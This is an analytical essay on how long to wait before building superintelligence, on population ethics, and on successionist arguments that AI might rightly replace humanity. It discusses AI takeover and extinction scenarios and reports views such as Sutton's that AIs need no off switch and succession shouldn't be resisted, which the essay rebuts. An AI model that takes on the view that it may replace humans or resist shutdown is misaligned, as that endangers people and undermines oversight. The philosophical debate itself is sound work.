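A reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested the timing model in a similar way, supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Living people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. If they would give up half, the best delay would be at least 28 years in every case the reader calculated.

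### Killing everyone with 97% probability, or 97% of people for certain

Suppose a superintelligence could give 3% of people, chosen at random, another 1,400 years of life by killing everybody else. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because either way each person has a 3% chance of a very long life. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Both options pass his test, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now.

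Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous. The launch seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, since the deal would leave 240 million survivors to rebuild, while the launch would probably leave nobody. The objection also applies to risks well below 97%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then in the timing model the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%, which under the model's assumptions is equivalent to killing 2.6 billion people for certain.

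Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that the risk is acceptable. It leaves out how gains and losses are spread among people, and it gives the same weight to the thousandth extra year as to the first. He also suggested two reasons to treat the cases differently. Killing people at random may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The deal would also be very unequal, because some people would die at once while others lived for centuries.

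The appeal to killing is plausible, but it doesn't clearly support the launch, because a company that launched a system it expected to kill everyone would be doing more than letting technology advance. The appeal to equality is strange because it favours the launch on the grounds that, if the launch goes wrong, nobody will survive to be better off than the dead.

### The young and the old

An average of 40 years leaves out large differences between people. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait.

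His basic formula shows how large the conflict can be. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months and launch at a risk of 48%. Someone with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years, until the risk was 11%. This understates the difference, because the formula assumes a constant death rate, whereas a healthy child is very unlikely to die in the next few decades.

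Many people think that policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. Someone could reply that an 80-year-old has already had a full life, so a child has the stronger claim not to be killed. Bostrom agrees that a much longer wait would be justified if life beyond about seventy added little. He rejects that premise because old age seems unattractive mainly due to illness, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

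This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to risk children's lives to extend their own. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, whereas a launch would force the same gamble on eight billion people with different interests. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks unanimous agreement is too much to ask, but he also thinks nobody should take such a step without the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

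If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, young people would also have a safer way to live longer, and they could wait much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom models this case by assuming that the death rate before launch falls to the level expected after a successful launch. In one scenario with a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. But a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that he gives no estimate of how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress has been slow so far, but that AI might speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence, which he took as another reason to pause as late as possible.

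### What living people want besides longer lives

Living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that its models leave out ordinary wishes, such as wanting one's children to be happy, wanting to understand the world one lives in, and not wanting the world to end. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

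If he is right about that, the model measures something different from what living people want. Disbelief may explain some of the gap, since few people expect anyone to live for 1,000 years. But most people would probably still hesitate if they believed it, and a method meant to serve living people has to account for that.

Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while children may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't work for unborn grandchildren, because they have no present interest in an early launch to offset their grandparents' wish for them to exist.

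Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had put off and might never write. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future, so the person-affecting view describes their behaviour better than equal concern for all possible people does. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He expected almost any politician to call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

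Habryka also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They too were all going to die, so by the same reasoning they should have risked human extinction for a good enough chance of living for centuries. If the gamble had failed, nobody now alive would exist. Someone with a strict person-affecting view wouldn't count that as a loss, but most people are glad their ancestors didn't take the gamble, and not only because they benefited.

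The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. One commenter feared that a small group might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and infers that the acceptable chance of building such a system could be higher than his figures for extinction. That follows only if the survivors' lives would be worth living. If they would be miserable, the acceptable chance could be lower.

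### Why Shulman and Thornley reach a more cautious conclusion

Shulman and Thornley also leave out future generations, but they recommend large programmes to prevent catastrophes, and nothing in their argument suggests hurrying towards superintelligence. The main reason is that they treat advanced AI only as a threat, counting the people a catastrophe would kill but not those whose lives AI might extend.

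In Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch depends heavily on how much a successful launch would lengthen or improve people's lives. If it wouldn't do either, m₁ would equal m₀, and the best time would be when the risk had fallen to zero. If it would add 20 years, people facing a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait almost 11 years, until the risk is about 6%. If it would add 1,360 years, they should wait only eight months.

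The two analyses also answer different questions. Shulman and Thornley ask how much money to spend on safety, and most of what they propose wouldn't slow AI down. Bostrom asks how long people should wait before launching it. His assumptions strengthen the case for spending. If people have 40 years left, lowering the risk of a fatal launch by one percentage point gives each of them about five months of life on average. If a successful launch would give them 1,400 years, the same reduction gives them 14 years. Someone who shares Bostrom's hopes and counts only living people should therefore be willing to pay much more for safety research than Shulman and Thornley suggest, but much less willing to wait for it.

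## Whether it is good to bring happy people into existence

Bostrom, Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their calculations for the sake of argument. Other philosophers leave them out on principle, because they think it is no loss if happy people never come to exist. Whether they are right is a question for population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist.

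### Making people happy and making happy people

A common objection to utilitarianism used to be that it obliges everyone to have as many children as possible, provided the children would be happy. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, answered that utilitarians want whoever exists to be as happy as possible, which implies nothing about how many people there should be.

Narveson judged any act by asking whose happiness it would increase. A couple who have a happy child haven't made the child happier, since the child didn't exist before, and nobody else may be any happier either. He imagined a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the kingdom. The average will go up, but no existing Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thought that people who want to increase the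 general happiness by having a happy child make the same mistake as the king.

He later wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality, and says he shares it although he has spent years arguing against it. Few people think a couple do wrong if they stay childless because they would be slightly happier that way. When governments decide how much to spend on safer roads, they count the people who would otherwise die but ignore the descendants those people will have, whose wellbeing would add up to far more.

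Narveson did think it wrong to have a child who would certainly be miserable. His two claims together make up what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, the view that a miserable life is a reason against creating someone but a happy life is no reason for it. The asymmetry is hard to explain because if a happy child is no better off for coming into existence, a miserable child should be no worse off. Narveson accepted that implication.

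He explained this by comparing the duty to prevent suffering with the duty to keep promises. People break the duty to keep promises only by making a promise and not keeping it, and nobody has to make as many promises as possible. Similarly, people fail in a parent's duty to prevent suffering only if there is a child whose suffering they could have prevented, so those who have no child have failed nobody.

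Narveson concluded that a universe with people in it is not morally better than an empty one. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, though he didn't know how to argue with someone who disagreed. Narveson called such preferences a matter of taste. That seems hasty, because Smart wasn't expecting to enjoy the larger universe himself.

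### When a different choice means different people

Narveson's test has a problem when a choice affects who will exist. *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases* (Johansson 2018) describes the typical case, in which someone creates a person with low but positive wellbeing when they could have created a different, much happier person. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child with a wellbeing of 20, or wait three months and have a different child with a wellbeing of 80. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed.

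Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and his example of a risky nuclear policy has the same structure. So does an AI takeover that leaves humanity powerless for a thousand years, with lives only just worth living. Before long, everyone alive would owe their existence to the takeover, so it would be worse for the first generation but not for any later one. Anyone who counts only effects on particular people would have to ignore nearly all of the thousand years.

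Someone who counts only people alive today has an even bigger problem, because they can't say why a future of bliss would be better than a future of hell if nobody now alive would see either (Greaves 2016, *Extinction risk and population ethics*).

### What it means for a life to be neutral

The other difficulty arises even with only one new person. Suppose a couple could have a daughter, Ann, with a wellbeing of 5 or of 9, or not have her at all, and that nobody else is affected. If creating a happy person is neutral, it is natural to infer that the world without Ann is exactly as good as the world with her at 5, and exactly as good as the world with her at 9. But two things that are each as good as a third are as good as each other, so it would make no difference whether Ann had 5 or 9. That can't be right, because 9 is better for her and worse for nobody.

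A defender of neutrality can reply that the world with Ann is neither better nor worse than the world without her, nor exactly as good. The contradiction then disappears, since two things can each be incomparable with a third even though one is better than the other. Greaves objects that if populations of different sizes were never comparable, a million extremely happy people would be no better than a million and one extremely miserable people. The defender can avoid this result by saying that only lives worth living are neutral.

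There is a stranger consequence, which Broome discovered. Here are three outcomes for Ann and an existing person, Ben:

| Outcome | Ben's wellbeing | Ann's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben alone** | 5 | Ann doesn't exist |
| **Unequal** | 5 | 1 |
| **Equal** | 4 | 4 |

Equal is better than Unequal, because the same two people have more wellbeing in total and share it evenly. Unequal isn't worse than Ben alone, because it only adds a life worth living. So Equal can't be worse than Ben alone either. But Ben has one unit less wellbeing in Equal than he has alone, and if the only other change, adding Ann, is neutral, it shouldn't cancel out his loss.

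Good lives can therefore cancel out bad things, and Mogensen uses this to answer a common objection to the asymmetry. Some future people are bound to be miserable, the objection goes, so if the happy ones count for nothing, it would be better for humanity to die out. If happy lives can cancel out miserable ones, however, a future with many happy people and a few miserable ones need not be worse than no future, so the asymmetry alone doesn't lead to Benatar's conclusion.

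Neutral lives can cancel out good things too. Suppose Ben would have 5 units of wellbeing if he existed alone, but if Ann also existed, he would have 6 and she would have 1. It would be better if both had 5. But that would only add Ann's neutral life to a world where Ben has 5 anyway, so it is no better than Ben existing alone. The outcome where Ben has 6 and Ann has 1 therefore can't be better than Ben existing alone either. Mogensen points out that the same thing might happen to the final value of humanity. Someone who thinks that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, as a cathedral is, and that new happy lives are neutral, may find that the billions of neutral lives needed to keep humanity going cancel out the value of preserving it.

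### Frick's conditional reasons

This is awkward for Frick, who accepts the asymmetry and also believes that humanity has final value. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014), he first defends the asymmetry as a claim about what people have reason to do, then derives a claim about which outcomes are better.

Frick thinks most philosophers are wrong to treat wellbeing as something to promote as much as possible. In his view, people's reasons to make someone's life go well are conditional on that person's existence, and take the form "if this person exists, make sure that their life is worth living". Parents comply with this if they have a happy child or no child, and violate it only if they have a miserable one. Narveson had compared having children to making promises, and Frick turns the comparison into a general theory.

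The same idea gives Frick an answer to the non-identity problem. The woman who could wait three months will have a child either way, so the condition will be met. She then has reason to choose the child who will be better off, even though neither child could complain. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020) presents the idea as a solution to both problems.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise Frick's theory but consider it more plausible than earlier attempts. Aaron (2022) attacks the comparison with promises. Reasons of kindness are reasons to act for people's sake, but Aaron denies that this means there is no reason to create happy people. Promises and lives do seem importantly different. A kept promise is valuable mainly because it isn't a broken one, whereas there seems to be more to a happy life than avoiding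 misery. Frick's theory describes the asymmetry very well, but someone who already thinks that happy lives are worth creating will see no reason to accept that wellbeing matters only conditionally.

### The asymmetry when outcomes are uncertain

Even a convincing explanation of the asymmetry would not be enough to guide decisions about AI, because those decisions involve risk. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) objects that hardly any version of the asymmetry is precise enough to apply to real choices, and tries to develop one that is.

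Thomas begins with choices whose outcomes are known for certain. Suppose Adam, who stands for the present generation, can either live alone or create three people: Eve and Cain, who would be happy, and Abel, who would be slightly miserable. If only complaints count, Adam should create nobody, because only Abel would have a complaint. Thomas finds this unconvincing. He borrows a distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. On his view, Eve and Cain's happiness can't require Adam to create them, but it can justify creating them along with Abel.

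Versions of the asymmetry differ over two further cases:

- **Adam has to give up some wellbeing, from 10 to 9, to create three happy people.** On a hard view he must not do it. On a soft view he may do it but doesn't have to.
- **Adam can make the same sacrifice so that the next generation consists of different and happier people.** On a narrow view he must not do it, because nobody in the less happy generation would have a complaint. On a wide view he should do it if they would be enough happier.

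Thomas develops a view that is both wide and hard. To compare two options, you add up three things: the effect on people who will exist either way, the effect on the quality of life of everyone else as far as their numbers match in the two options, and any misery, but not happiness, among the extra people in the larger population.

He then proves that, given three principles about how to treat chances, a theory's verdicts about cases without risk determine its verdicts about cases with risk. One of the principles is that the decision should stay the same if everybody is cloned, so that each person has a double with exactly the same interests. For the wide, hard view, the result is that you do the same sum using the expected number of people and their expected wellbeing.

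Suppose an AI safety measure raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 91% but lowers the wellbeing of each of the eight billion people now alive by one unit, even after allowing for the deaths it might prevent. If humanity survives, there will be 100 billion future people with a wellbeing of 50 each. The measure adds a billion future people in expectation, but on this view they count for nothing, so the measure is wrong because it makes people now alive worse off.

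If the measure would also raise future people's wellbeing from 50 to 55, an expected 90 billion people would gain five units each, or 450 billion in total, compared with a loss of 8 billion. The measure would then be required, even if it changed who all those people are. On a narrow view it would still be wrong, because nobody in the future would be miserable without it.

The future therefore still matters if the asymmetry is true. Thomas thinks that almost any version of the asymmetry supports work to make miserable future lives fewer and less miserable. Preventing an AI takeover that creates vast numbers of suffering minds would matter a great deal, while preventing a painless extinction would matter only for the sake of people now alive.

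A drawback of Thomas's view is that its judgements about what to choose don't fit into a single ranking. You should choose Ben alone over Equal, and Equal over Unequal, but you may choose either Ben alone or Unequal. Thomas suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, because majority preferences can also fail to form a single ranking, as when majorities prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Greaves concludes that no person-affecting theory of which outcomes are better is coherent, but this doesn't rule out Thomas's view, which is a theory of what to choose.

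### The repugnant conclusion

Greaves instead favours the total view, Sidgwick's approach of ranking outcomes by their total wellbeing. It avoids both earlier problems. The woman should wait for the happier child because 80 is more than 20, and creating Ann at 9 is better than creating her at 5, which is better than not creating her at all. On this view, creating happiness is just as important as preventing an equal amount of misery. Pummer comes close to this in *Adding Happy People*, arguing that people have about as much reason to settle the galaxy with trillions of happy people as to prevent trillions of miserable lives.

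Parfit found a consequence of the total view that he could not accept. Compare 10 billion people who have wonderful lives, with a wellbeing of 100 each, with 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each. The totals are:

- 10 billion × 100 = 1 trillion
- 2 trillion × 1 = 2 trillion

The total view implies that, however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He suggested imagining these lives as having no suffering, but nothing in them except muzak and potatoes.

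It is surprisingly hard to avoid. Start with the 10 billion people at 100, and suppose that they could all be slightly better off if another 1.99 trillion people existed somewhere else:

| Population | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 10 billion people at 100 | 1 trillion |
| **Mixed** | 10 billion at 101 and 1.99 trillion at 0.1 | about 1.2 trillion |
| **Huge** | 2 trillion people at 1 | 2 trillion |

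Mixed seems better than Small, since everyone in Small would be better off in Mixed and the extra people are glad to be alive. Huge seems better than Mixed, because the same number of people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. If both judgements are right, Huge is better than Small. To reject that conclusion, you have to reject one of the judgements or deny that together they imply it.

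Greaves points out that the conclusion is about imaginary populations, and that people who accept the total view don't in practice have to favour more births until life is barely worth living. They might even want fewer people for now, because a larger population would probably speed up technology more than the growth of good institutions, which could make extinction more likely. The conclusion still matters in practice if the future might contain large numbers of very brief lives. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of copied digital minds in which copies that exist for minutes or hours do most of the work. On the total view, such a future could be wonderful if each copy's short life was slightly good.

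### Other theories, and why none of them is comfortable

People who reject the repugnant conclusion often turn to the average view, which says the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. This view clearly favors the 10 billion people. But suppose ten people exist with a wellbeing of 100 each. Adding one tormented person at −10 would lower the average to 90, while adding ten happy people at 50 would lower it to 75. The average view therefore implies that it would be better to add the tormented person, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

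Greaves adds that the average has to include everyone who ever lives. Whether it is good to have a child today would then depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant.

Another option is a critical-level view, which measures each life's wellbeing relative to some threshold. With a threshold of 10, each of the 2 trillion drab lives makes the world worse by 9, so the smaller population is far better. But this view has a sadistic conclusion of its own. Adding ten people at 5 would make things worse by 50, while adding one person at −10 would make them worse by only 20. So it would be better to create one person whose life is a torment than ten people who are glad to be alive. Mogensen notes that, on this view, a future full of Hanson's short-lived copies would be a catastrophe even if every copy enjoyed its existence.

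In 2000 the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that these difficulties are unavoidable. His theorem is about theories that rank populations by people's wellbeing alone. He considered three modest principles:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the happier population is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
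- Adding a large enough number of very happy people and one slightly miserable person is at least as good as adding the same number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Arrhenius showed that any theory that satisfies a certain set of conditions leads to the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or the conclusion that an unequal population can be better than an equal population of the same size that has more wellbeing. There are now several theorems of this kind. Greaves (2017) infers in *Population axiology* that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

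Every rival to the total view also has consequences that are hard to accept. This weakens the repugnant conclusion as an objection to the total view, but it doesn't show that the total view is true.

The theories differ greatly over AI. The table assumes that future people would have good lives if humanity survived. It compares the loss of those lives in an extinction with the effect on later generations of a takeover that left just as many people with poorer lives, though still worth living:

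| Theory | Loss of future people through extinction | Poorer lives after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | An enormous loss, which grows with the number of people | An enormous loss |
| **Average** | A loss only if they would have been happier than the average person so far | A loss, because the average falls |
| **Critical-level** | An enormous loss if their wellbeing would have been above the threshold, a gain if it would have been below | An enormous loss |
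| **Narrow person-affecting** | No loss | No loss, once everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed |
| **Wide person-affecting** | No loss | An enormous loss |

On the average view, even a very long future adds only a limited amount of value. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average wellbeing of 20, and future people would have an average of 50. The overall average would rise to 35 if there were 100 billion future people and to about 47 if there were a trillion, but it could not rise above 50 however many there were.

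Narrow and wide theorists can still condemn extinction because it kills everyone alive. They disagree about the takeover, where the non-identity problem arises.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

The debate is unsettled, so nobody should be certain of any row in the table. In Appendix B of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that person-affecting views have trouble explaining why it is good to avoid creating miserable lives. He also thinks preventing extinction is very important even after allowing for theories on which it doesn't matter whether future people exist.

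In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord give this argument a mathematical form. They prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind, by multiplying what is at stake on each theory by the probability that the theory is true. They object to acting on whichever theory seems most likely, because if that theory has only a 10% chance of being right, you might choose something that you are 90% sure is much worse than the alternative.

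In their example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, which comes to 70 trillion future lives. Everyone now alive can give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The two sides of the calculation are:

- **Cost to the living:** 7 billion × 0.001, or the wellbeing of 7 million lives.
- **Expected gain on the total view:** 70 trillion ÷ 100,000, or 700 million lives.

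On the total view, the sacrifice gains a net 693 million lives. If only living people count, it loses 7 million. The gain is 99 times the loss, so someone torn between the two views should make the sacrifice if they think the total view has more than a 1% chance of being right.

The same reasoning greatly lowers Bostrom's 97% threshold for launching a superintelligence now rather than never. Suppose someone gives the total view a 1% chance of being right, accepts Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, and expects humanity to survive without AI. Humanity's survival is then worth 62,500 years of life for each living person, which is 1% of its value on the total view. The highest acceptable risk falls to about 2%. If humanity instead faces a 7% risk of extinction from other causes, which a safe superintelligence would remove, the highest acceptable risk is about 9%.

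These results assume that a benefit to a living person is worth the same on both views, which the theories themselves don't settle. Mogensen discusses a proposal to rescale theories so that each has equal influence on the decision at hand, apart from its probability. With only two options, the more probable theory then always determines the choice, regardless of the number of future people. Greaves and Ord also leave out theories on which some outcomes are incomparable or can't be put in a consistent order. People who believe in the asymmetry have most reason to accept those theories, given what happened to Ann.

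Dividing probability among critical-level views would also change the result. Someone who gives the total view a 40% chance and a view with a threshold of 10 a 10% chance should act as if they gave a 50% chance to a view with a threshold of 2. The higher threshold makes little difference if future people will be very happy. But if most of them would have a wellbeing of 1, it creates an enormous reason not to preserve humanity, where the total view alone would give an enormous reason to preserve it.

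A deeper objection is that if enough future lives are at stake, the total view overrides the other theories even when it is very unlikely to be true. If there could be 10²⁴ future lives, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, the sacrifice in the example is worth making even for someone who gives the total view only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true.

Greaves and Ord compare this with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to repay you with any benefit you name. However unlikely you think this is, you can name a benefit large enough to make the expected value of handing over your wallet positive. Few people think you should hand it over. Greaves and Ord accept that expected value reasoning goes wrong in such extreme cases, but they don't think this discredits it in ordinary ones. Insuring a house is sensible even if the chance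 of making a claim is well below 1%. They think an honest inquirer should probably give the total view at least a 1% chance, which makes preventing extinction more like buying insurance than like paying the mugger.

This is a good reply for a future of 70 trillion people and a sacrifice of 0.1%. It works less well for larger numbers, because insurance makes sense only when the premium is reasonable. With 10²⁴ future lives and a 1% chance that the total view is right, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 10 billion lives. The eight billion people now alive should then be willing to give up everything they have to achieve that reduction. Greaves and Ord suggest looking for a modest correction to expected value that affects only extreme cases, but they don't provide one. Without it, we can't tell how large a sacrifice is too large.

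## Whether AI successors would preserve what is valuable about humanity

In the largest estimates of the number of future lives, almost all the lives are digital. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures for a settled Milky Way, only about one life in a billion is biological. Digital minds may not need humans in order to exist. An AI system that killed everyone might then fill the galaxy with happy minds, and someone who cares only about maximizing wellbeing might think that little had gone wrong.

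### Whether humanity could survive without humans

Several leading writers on existential risk define humanity broadly enough that it can include AI successors. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or aren't biological. (A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake.) Ord writes that if people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his definition should include them. By these definitions, an AI could kill every member of our species without making humanity extinct.

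They have a good reason to define it so broadly. In a million years our descendants may well belong to a different species, and few people would call that extinction if the change happened gradually. But the same definitions can cover a machine that took the planet by force. Researchers at Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes wrote "x-risk" for threats to all Earth-originating intelligent life and "hx-risk" for threats to humans, according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), which readers attribute to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. An AI that wiped out humans and then built a flourishing civilisation would be an hx-risk but hardly an x-risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the death of all humans as existential only on the assumption that humanity's prospects would end too. Anyone who thinks AIs could inherit those prospects has to define what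 would make them a continuation of humanity.

Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that defining humanity as all living humans isn't enough either. She describes cases in which our species survives but people who worry about extinction would find the outcome just as troubling. In one, the only survivors of a catastrophe are a man and a woman who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, ending science, art and complex language. In the last, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a world dictatorship.

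If what matters is reason, culture and flourishing, however, machines might have all three. Finneron-Burns doesn't want to count them, so she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Here is whether humanity survives in each case:

| Case | All living humans | Earth-originating intelligent life | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two survivors can't rebuild** | Survives | Survives | Ends |
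| **A virus destroys reason** | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| **Everyone is wretched** | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| **Conscious AIs replace everyone** | Ends | Survives | Ends |

Her definition oddly implies that if a dictatorship made everyone wretched and a revolution later freed them, humanity would come back from extinction. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived the dictatorship but lost most of what made its survival worth having. Bostrom can say this, since he counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even though intelligent life continues.

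In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli starts instead from what kind of thing each of us is. Animalists think each of us is a human organism. On their view, a machine without a living body can't be one of us, so an AI that killed every human would make us extinct even if the machines thrived afterwards. Others think each of us is a mind, which lasts as long as enough of its memories, plans and character do. On this view, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what minds need. An ordinary computer can't be conscious if consciousness needs living tissue. But if consciousness needs only the right kind of information processing, as functionalists believe, some AIs could be our "exceptionally gifted brethren".

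Sauchelli tests animalism with a case in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with artificial parts, until little more than the brain is left. An animalist has to call this extinction, even if everyone keeps their memories and friendships. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

The theory that we are minds gives less support to the case for AI successors than it seems to. It implies that a particular person could survive in a machine that continued their memories and plans. A newly built AI doesn't continue anyone's memories or plans, so although it might be one of us in the way a newborn baby is, no one who died would survive in it.

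### The case for letting AI replace humanity

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Their best argument is a utilitarian one, and Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a version that runs roughly like this:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it.
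2. People will probably soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose.
3. These beings could have better lives than humans.
4. People should therefore bring about their own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to the artificial beings.

Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion people with a wellbeing of 50 each or a trillion artificial beings with a wellbeing of 100 each. The artificial population would have 200 times as much total wellbeing. Anyone who prefers the humans needs a reason. Most people now think it is wrong to give someone's happiness less weight because of their race or sex, and successionists don't see why it should matter whether a mind runs on cells or on chips.

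The premises don't fully support the conclusion. The argument requires that living people lose little, so it can't justify killing them, only something like a voluntary end to having children. It is also unclear why humans would have to die out at all. Shulman and Bostrom have described a compromise in which AIs that are extremely good at turning resources into happiness get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. AI Frontiers compares this to keeping humans in a terrarium, but 0.01% of the Milky Way's stars would be at least ten million stars.

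On the total view, even this small reserve is a waste, but a person would have to be extremely sure of that view to justify taking it away. Suppose keeping the reserve reduces the value of the future by 0.01% if successionists are right, and replacing humanity loses all of that value if they are wrong. If the future is worth the same on both views, Greaves and Ord's method favours replacement only for someone more than 99.99% sure that successionists are right.

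Sigal Samuel met some successionists for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). At an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if humans didn't survive, because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

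Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks few people hold such views, but that those who do are in positions of great influence. Andrew Critch, the researcher who coined the term "successionism", estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior, and about 5% because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and people in the industry have reasons to keep quiet about such opinions.

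In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans, though Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

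Sutton once asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all. He compares AIs to children and says no parent would want a button for switching off a child who does the wrong thing. When a journalist asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA" (Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). He has also said that succession to AI is inevitable and that people shouldn't resist it.

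His comparison with children weakens his argument. Parents don't want an off switch for their child, but they spend years trying to make sure the child won't grow up to kill people, and nobody thinks they would have to accept it if the child decided to kill them. The fact that something is inevitable isn't a reason to welcome it either. Everyone dies eventually, but people still look both ways before crossing the road because they don't want to die sooner.

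Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wants to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe and thinks it is a mistake to stay attached to the human form. Brilliant machines that felt nothing would achieve that goal as well as happy ones, so a utilitarian has no reason to share it.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the appeal of these ideas to the strain of working on a technology that might end humanity, which leads people to look for a story in which they are heroes and the future will be good. This is plausible, but opponents of succession may have an evolved bias towards their own kind, and neither explanation shows which side is right.

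### Whether people may prefer their own kind

Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in her definition because it matters to us that humans are the ones who reason, create and flourish. Sauchelli objects that a feeling of kinship can guide policy only if there is a strong enough reason for it to matter.

Bernard Williams, whose distinction she relies on, thought people didn't need such a reason. In "The Human Prejudice" he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to manage the Earth and might conclude that it would be better off without humans. If some people found the aliens' arguments convincing, Williams thought the question to ask them was which side they were on. Which species has culture and reason may not matter from the universe's point of view, but people don't make their decisions from that point of view.

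The AI researcher Nina Panickssery makes a similar point about families. She admits that it would be hard to defend a theory on which only biological humans have value. But she prefers her own relatives to strangers and wouldn't have them killed or sterilised to make room for people who were cleverer, kinder and happier, and she feels the same way about humanity.

Panickssery could accept very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and welcomes the next, much as our ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet.

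One reply is that people shouldn't act on a preference just because it comes naturally, since they also have a natural urge to hurt their rivals. But that urge harms other people, and wanting one's family to survive usually doesn't. A stronger objection is that humanity isn't much like a family. Someone who feels no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to the machines of that time isn't making an obvious mistake.

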